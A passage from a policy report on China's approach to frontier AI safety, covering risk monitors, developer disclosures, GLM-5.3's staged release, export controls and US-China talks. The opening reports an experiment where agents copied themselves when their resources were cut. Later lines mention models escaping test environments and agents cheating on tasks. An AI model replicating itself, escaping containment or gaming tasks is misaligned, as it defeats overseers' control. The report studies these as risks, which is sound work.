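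One of the laboratory's experiments tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. The researchers gave agents a job running computer systems, then either put the system under sudden heavy load or began to take away the agent's computing resources. They recorded whether the agent concluded that it had to act, decided to copy itself, made a working copy and checked the result. AI Safety in China reports that more than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

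Chinese institutes can therefore run such tests. But the laboratory has no power to stop another developer's release, and the regulators who have that power test for something else.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI publishes the most regular independent comparison. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor covers models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, it measures how capable a model is and how safely it behaves, then combines the scores in a "Risk Index". A model that scores high on virology but reliably refuses to help with weapons gets a lower index than an equally capable model that helps.

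The first results, from 2025, showed record risks in all four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index rose over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell, which suggests that some Chinese developers were improving their safeguards without publishing a policy.

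In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The 2025 percentages track the highest index so far, which can never fall. One reckless developer can raise it even if every other model becomes safer. The August figures came from a new version of the monitor, launched in July, so a change in method may account for part of the rise.

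Concordia AI's work for Chinese developers gives it expertise but also a reason not to offend them. An outside group that tests 15 companies' models probably can't bring out each model's full abilities as its developer could. The monitor is still valuable because it names models and repeats its tests, while CAICT usually publishes anonymous results.

### What Chinese developers publish

Foreign developers' published safety policies specify when a developer must hold a model back. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they also specify when the developer will test the model, and require tests that bring out the model's full capabilities.

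At least 12 companies worldwide had such policies by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). None of the leading Chinese developers had one. When DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model around that time, it published no safety tests. An anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities in private, but outsiders cannot check this.

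Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models within weeks of a rival with similar capabilities, but did not present comparable evaluations.

In 2025, a DeepSeek employee and an Alibaba employee co-wrote an article in *Science* with the lead drafters of two expert AI laws. The article urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems.

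#### Grades and evaluations in 2026

In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, gave DeepSeek a failing grade in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so bad safety practice is not limited to Chinese companies.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied largely on public documents and a survey, which DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer. The grades therefore partly measure disclosure, and a developer that tested carefully but disclosed nothing would do badly.

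Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu. The model was only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind in safety.

#### The staged release of GLM-5.3

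Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

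This is the clearest case so far of a Chinese developer changing a release because of a dangerous capability. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their models with the strongest hacking skills. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the American companies require organisations to register before using these models, whereas Z.ai's restriction was temporary.

The two-week delay gives defenders some time to fix flaws before attackers have the model, but it doesn't stop attackers from downloading the weights afterwards and removing the safeguards. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before the tests were over, which suggests that it expected to release the weights whatever the tests showed. A policy with thresholds would have made the release depend on the results.

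Borrowing is a "plausible" explanation for Z.ai's staged release. The company had promised in Seoul to assess severe risks before release, and it could see what its American rivals were doing. But any company with a powerful hacking tool might think of a short delay on its own.

Other Chinese developers have taken smaller steps. By the end of October, Concordia AI had reported a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi, and work by DeepSeek to stop agents from cheating on their tasks. These changes in practice may matter more than a document would. But outsiders still can't tell from them in advance which test result would stop a release, and it isn't clear that any leading Chinese developer has published a policy that specifies this.

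### Duties on developers in California, New York and the EU

Safety policies were voluntary for companies when governments first promoted them. Three jurisdictions have since passed laws that require these policies or something close to them. The table compares those laws with China's rules.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | November 2025, for the content standard |
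| Main target | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Much the same as California | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Public services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Catastrophic risk | Publish a safety policy and follow it | Publish a safety policy and follow it | Test models, then assess and reduce the risks | No specific duty |
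| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay | Voluntary guide asks companies to notify regulators |
| Approval before release | No | No | No | Yes in practice, mainly for content |

If California's law had applied to GLM-5.3, Z.ai would have had to publish a policy on catastrophic risks and a summary of its risk assessment before releasing the model. It could have been fined for breaking its own policy, but it wouldn't have needed anyone's permission to release the model.

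China's CAC can keep a chatbot off the market until its answers are acceptable, which is a stronger power than California has. But it hasn't used that power to make developers test for catastrophic risks or say what they would do about them.

### A proposal to use powers China already has

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in December 2025, argues that China should adopt published safety policies and could do so without creating new institutions. The argument starts from China's own emergency rules.

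At the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, Xi called for early warning and emergency response. The national emergency plan of the same year put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese emergency law also covers prevention and preparation, so officials needn't wait for a disaster to act. A safety policy is this kind of preparation for AI, because the developer tests for danger and decides how to respond before anything goes wrong.

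Chinese regulators already make developers filter their data and test their models against 31 risks. They could next use the same process to require developers to have a safety policy and to test whether their models can help with biological weapons. Ng similarly suggested in 2024 that regulators could ask developers to include biological risks in the self-assessment they file with the algorithm registry.

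Supporters add that the policies would cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, and that binding rules at home would make China's calls for international cooperation on AI safety more credible.

The proposal may have a way to reach the regulators through Geng Hong, one of the paper's co-authors. The content standard lists a drafter with the same name. If they are the same person, someone who helped write the existing test also wants to extend it.

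Concordia AI describes two other proposals by Chinese scholars. In early 2026, the team behind the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law outlined changes for a fourth version. The changes would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take technical measures to prevent a catastrophe. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University studied American and European approaches to open-source AI, then proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models in China. The centre would sort the models by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. The Tongji paper openly draws on foreign law, but neither proposal is binding.

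#### Objections

The most serious practical problem is open-weight models. According to the *Science* article, Chinese regulation focuses on providers of AI services and exempts the open-sourcing of models. A developer that only posts its weights online may therefore never face the test the proposal would extend, and many leading Chinese models reach users this way. To cover these models, regulators would have to change the rules as well as the test.

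Dangerous capabilities are also harder to test for than forbidden speech. A junior employee can judge whether a chatbot has insulted a national hero, but only a specialist can judge whether its advice would help someone grow a virus. Models have broken out of test environments, so the testing needs safeguards too. The CAC could get the expertise it lacks from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so this objection justifies starting slowly but not forgoing the tests.

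It is also uncertain how well the foreign policies work. According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index credited companies with provisions on loss of control but judged that these would not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping. This applies even to the companies with the most detailed policies. China would be copying a procedure that makes developers look for danger but does not guarantee that they will find it or act on it.

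A Chinese version might not be public either, because developers could file their policies with the CAC, as they now file their self-assessments. The state would learn what each company had promised, but outside researchers couldn't point out broken promises, and allowing them to do so is much of the value of publishing a policy.

Finally, the government may not want the restraint such a policy implies. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and may have won China some goodwill. A rule that could keep the best models private would clearly sacrifice some of these benefits, and officials would have to weigh that loss against a disaster that hasn't happened.

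## Borrowing from a rival: export controls and the call to slow AI

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed limiting who may take the country's most advanced AI models abroad. The proposal does not address the harm those models could do. The commerce and science ministries want to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. The United States has used the same kind of tool, export controls, against Chinese AI companies since at least 2019. A month before the draft, Beijing had rejected an American executive's call for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development, which was supposed to protect everyone.

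### What the export-control draft covers

Companies can't export technologies that the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft adds 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones. The new prohibitions include the core technologies of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. They would probably cover an agent that runs a power grid but not one that books restaurants.

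Models can also fall under the controls because of their size or rank. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists three of the draft's tests: training that took 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking in certain assessments. These tests probably define the restricted group rather than the prohibited one, since a Chinese researcher told the Global Times that "core" models are prohibited and "important" ones restricted.

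DeepSeek-V3, which fell short of the EU's compute threshold, would also miss both numerical tests, with about a thirtieth of the required training operations and about a third of the required parameters. It might still have qualified on rank when it came out. The ranking test is the hardest to apply because the draft doesn't identify which rankings count. Most models also lose rank as newer ones appear, so a restriction based on rank alone might last only months.

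#### Transferring a technology or selling access to it

The commerce ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a German carmaker pays to use a Chinese model through an application programming interface (API), its software sends questions to the developer's computers and receives only answers, so the developer needs no licence. If the developer instead installs the model on the carmaker's servers in Munich, the technology has moved and the controls apply. Like API access, websites, apps, subscription software and small versions of a model that run on users' devices are outside the controls.

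Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

The draft is less clear about Chinese companies' own use of computers abroad. A company that runs a model on its own overseas cloud may qualify for an automatic licence. But according to EconoTimes, researchers at major Chinese laboratories have been asking whether the controls apply when they train or run models on foreign-owned servers abroad.

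One part of the package took effect at once, on 16 October. It requires companies to register certain transfers, including sales of technology to foreigners, licences for use overseas, and deals that give a foreign entity effective control. The requirement also applies to unfinished deals. The public could comment on the catalogue itself until 15 November.

#### Open-weight models

Posting a model's weights online transfers the technology to everyone at once. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it wouldn't affect models that people can already download. For new releases, China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that the ministries propose automatic licensing for "eligible" AI exports, including open-source ones. Officials normally grant an automatic licence to anyone who files the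 right papers, so it is closer to a notification than a permission. Developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek could probably keep publishing their models, but officials would have a chance to learn of a restricted release in advance and could later narrow the eligibility conditions.

Requiring an export licence could matter for safety because the content test for chatbots doesn't apply to developers that only post weights. The requirement would let officials stop such a release, but only beforehand, since published technology is exempt. However, none of the published descriptions of the draft mentions a test for dangerous capabilities, so officials might have no evidence for refusing a licence.

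The ministries give safety as one of their reasons. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the commerce ministry wants to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The ministries also mention preventing "loss of control" and the improper spread of technology. Here, "loss of control" could mean that operators lose control of an AI system or that the Chinese state loses control of a technology.

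The draft is milder than an idea officials discussed earlier in the year. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about possibly restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The October draft lets these companies keep selling through APIs, so they can retain foreign customers they would have lost under a ban on access. It isn't known whether the July talks led to the draft.

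### Did China borrow its export controls?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025, the Biden administration added a control on model weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The table compares both American controls with the Chinese draft.

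| | US controls on chips | US control on model weights | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Limit China's computing power | Keep the best closed models from rivals | Keep core technology in China |
| Threshold | Performance of the chip | More than 10^26 training operations | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten place |
| Remote use | Licences for chips in some data centres that serve Chinese companies | API access not covered | API access not covered |
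| Published weights | Not relevant | Exempt | Exempt once public; automatic licences for eligible new releases |
| Status | In force | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Proposed in October 2026 |

The chip controls are a poor match for the Chinese draft because they deny China something it needs to build AI, while the draft keeps finished technology at home. The two governments also treat remote use differently. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese laboratory that trains its models in a foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia could therefore depend on an American licence for the chips and perhaps a Chinese one for the technology it takes there.

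The withdrawn American control on weights is much closer to the Chinese text. It also set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, did not restrict API customers and exempted published weights. The threshold is the best evidence of borrowing, because Chinese regulators had previously preferred to count users. The drafters could have found it in several American texts, including Biden's 2023 order on AI and California's safety law. But 10^26 is a round number, and drafters who wanted to cover only the largest models might have chosen it independently. The American control had no equivalent of the Chinese tests for parameters and rank.

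#### The TikTok precedent

China had its own reasons to use the catalogue. The commerce ministry has revised it several times since 2001, and its spokesperson called the new draft "a routine part of technology trade management". The most relevant revision came in August 2020, when President Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted part, so ByteDance would have needed a Chinese licence to include its algorithm in a sale. Americans could still use TikTok in the meantime. The 2020 revision already distinguished between using a service and transferring the technology behind it, which is the main distinction in the 2026 draft.

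American pressure was behind the 2020 revision, but it gave Beijing a problem rather than a policy, much as ChatGPT did two years later.

Chinese commentary on the draft mentions foreign practice only in general terms. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade, told the Global Times that the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea all manage technology exports. He also accused "certain countries" of using such measures to hold back Chinese research. Cui was defending the draft as normal, and his comparison doesn't show that the drafters used a particular foreign rule.

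American influence on the compute threshold is "plausible". Borrowing is "not shown" for the rest of the draft, because the catalogue and the TikTok case explain it at least as well as American influence would.

### The call to slow AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would "require cooperation with China". He also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to maintain controls on advanced chips, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

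For China, the proposal would have meant slowing down while behind. If both countries slowed equally, the American lead would remain, and continued chip controls might increase it. Chinese editors had cut a passage hostile to the Communist Party from an earlier essay by Amodei, but diplomats could hardly remove the objectionable part of this proposal, because preserving the American lead was one of its aims.

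China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it considers AI a "core sovereignty capability".

The same month, China's state security minister named Anthropic's Mythos model as a possible threat to Chinese infrastructure. An official who shared that fear would probably distrust a plan from Anthropic that also slowed its Chinese competitors.

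#### Rejecting the proposal or the concern

Beijing's refusal doesn't show that it dismisses the risk Amodei described. In July, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". In November, he repeated the point to Trump and called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Version 3.0 of China's safety framework, released the same month as Amodei's call, warns of AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Trump, by contrast, called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" that September.

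China did not get this concern from Amodei's proposal. Xi's July statement came two months earlier, and the committee that Xue Lan chaired had already called for human control of AI in 2021.

It is harder to judge how much the concern affects what the government does. A general statement about human control does not require the government to act, and it suits a party that wants to control the technology. The current Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment warned that neither China nor the United States appeared prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

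Amodei's proposal called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, so China's answer doesn't show whether it objected more to the slowdown or to the lead. A better test of Beijing's concern would be a slowdown that didn't preserve that lead, such as one that required more restraint from whoever was ahead or came with looser chip controls.

### The official talks

The two governments were already planning talks when Amodei made his proposal. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they had agreed at the Beijing summit in May to hold new AI safety talks. They held the first dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

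During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the governments couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

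Chinese regulators could borrow American ideas through the dialogue if officials exchange methods as well as opinions. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected them to do so. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two sides would share testing methods. A fuller version of the same report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), quotes Bessent as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China already tests chatbots before release, but mainly for content. American methods for finding dangerous capabilities would fill a gap in those tests, if Chinese regulators wanted to use them.

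But the September texts promise only an exchange of views, so Bessent's statement describes an American expectation. The first dialogue may also have missed the people who write China's AI rules because it was held within trade talks. The commerce ministry announced that session, but the CAC and TC260 decide what Chinese developers must test for. Chow reports that some former American officials support the talks partly because the talks could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, and may be careful about what they share as a result.

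#### The incident channel

The channel could affect Chinese rules more directly. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and begins attacking computers in other countries. Before Beijing can warn Washington, the laboratory has to tell its regulator, and the regulator has to decide the incident is serious enough to report. TC260's voluntary guide already asks companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but if Beijing had promised to give warnings, it might want to make this mandatory. It could then borrow reporting deadlines from California or New York, or adapt its own rules on cybersecurity incidents.

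By mid-November the governments hadn't explained how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements didn't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

#### The Shenzhen summit

When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed AI but published no new rules for it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", but Xinhua's account doesn't mention any. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Any guardrails were therefore probably intentions rather than commitments.

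China's foreign ministry said in September that it was willing to continue bilateral talks with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

By early December, the two governments had confirmed a dialogue and an incident channel. It was unclear whether the November round had taken place as a separate meeting. Xi and Trump were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

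### What decides whether China accepts an idea?

The export controls and the call to slow AI help to compare, roughly, three factors that may affect whether Chinese regulators borrow a foreign idea: where it comes from, what China would lose by adopting it, and how well it fits the regulators' existing tools.

China does not seem to reject ideas just because they are American. It has condemned US export controls on AI, yet it proposed its own, with a threshold that may well come from the US. American origin could explain the response to Amodei, but Beijing also agreed to a dialogue with the US government that same month. An idea's source may matter more for how officials present it than for whether they adopt it. The official explanation of China's privacy law cited the EU as a source of useful experience, while the commerce ministry presented the draft export controls as routine.

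What China stood to lose explains both decisions. The export draft protects Chinese technology and lets companies keep their foreign API customers, so China gives up fairly little. Amodei's plan would have slowed Chinese developers while they were behind. The explanation also fits the ministries' choice to leave out the limits on foreign access that officials had discussed in July, which would have been expensive. But almost any decision can be explained this way afterwards, and the explanation would be more convincing if someone could use it to predict one.

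How well a foreign idea fits China's existing rules and powers explains the export controls well, since the draft fits an existing catalogue and a precedent from 2020. It is a poor explanation for China's response to the call to slow AI, because the government could probably slow its own developers if it wanted to. It can already keep chatbots off the market, and Su argues that its centralised authority over infrastructure and business may leave it better placed than Washington to respond to an AI disaster. Fit seems to influence the form a borrowed idea takes more than whether China accepts it.

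Cost is the best of the three answers, but two events aren't enough to establish it, and these two also differ in other ways. Chinese ministries wrote the export draft and can change it themselves, whereas Amodei runs a company and was asking for an international arrangement that nobody had worked out in detail.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a more useful case. The methods would be American, and they would fit the assessment that Chinese chatbots already undergo. They would do little to hold back Chinese AI if regulators only collected the results, but much more if a bad result could block the release of a leading Chinese model. If China decides what to borrow based on how much it would hold back its AI, it is likely to accept the tests more readily than any duty to act on them.
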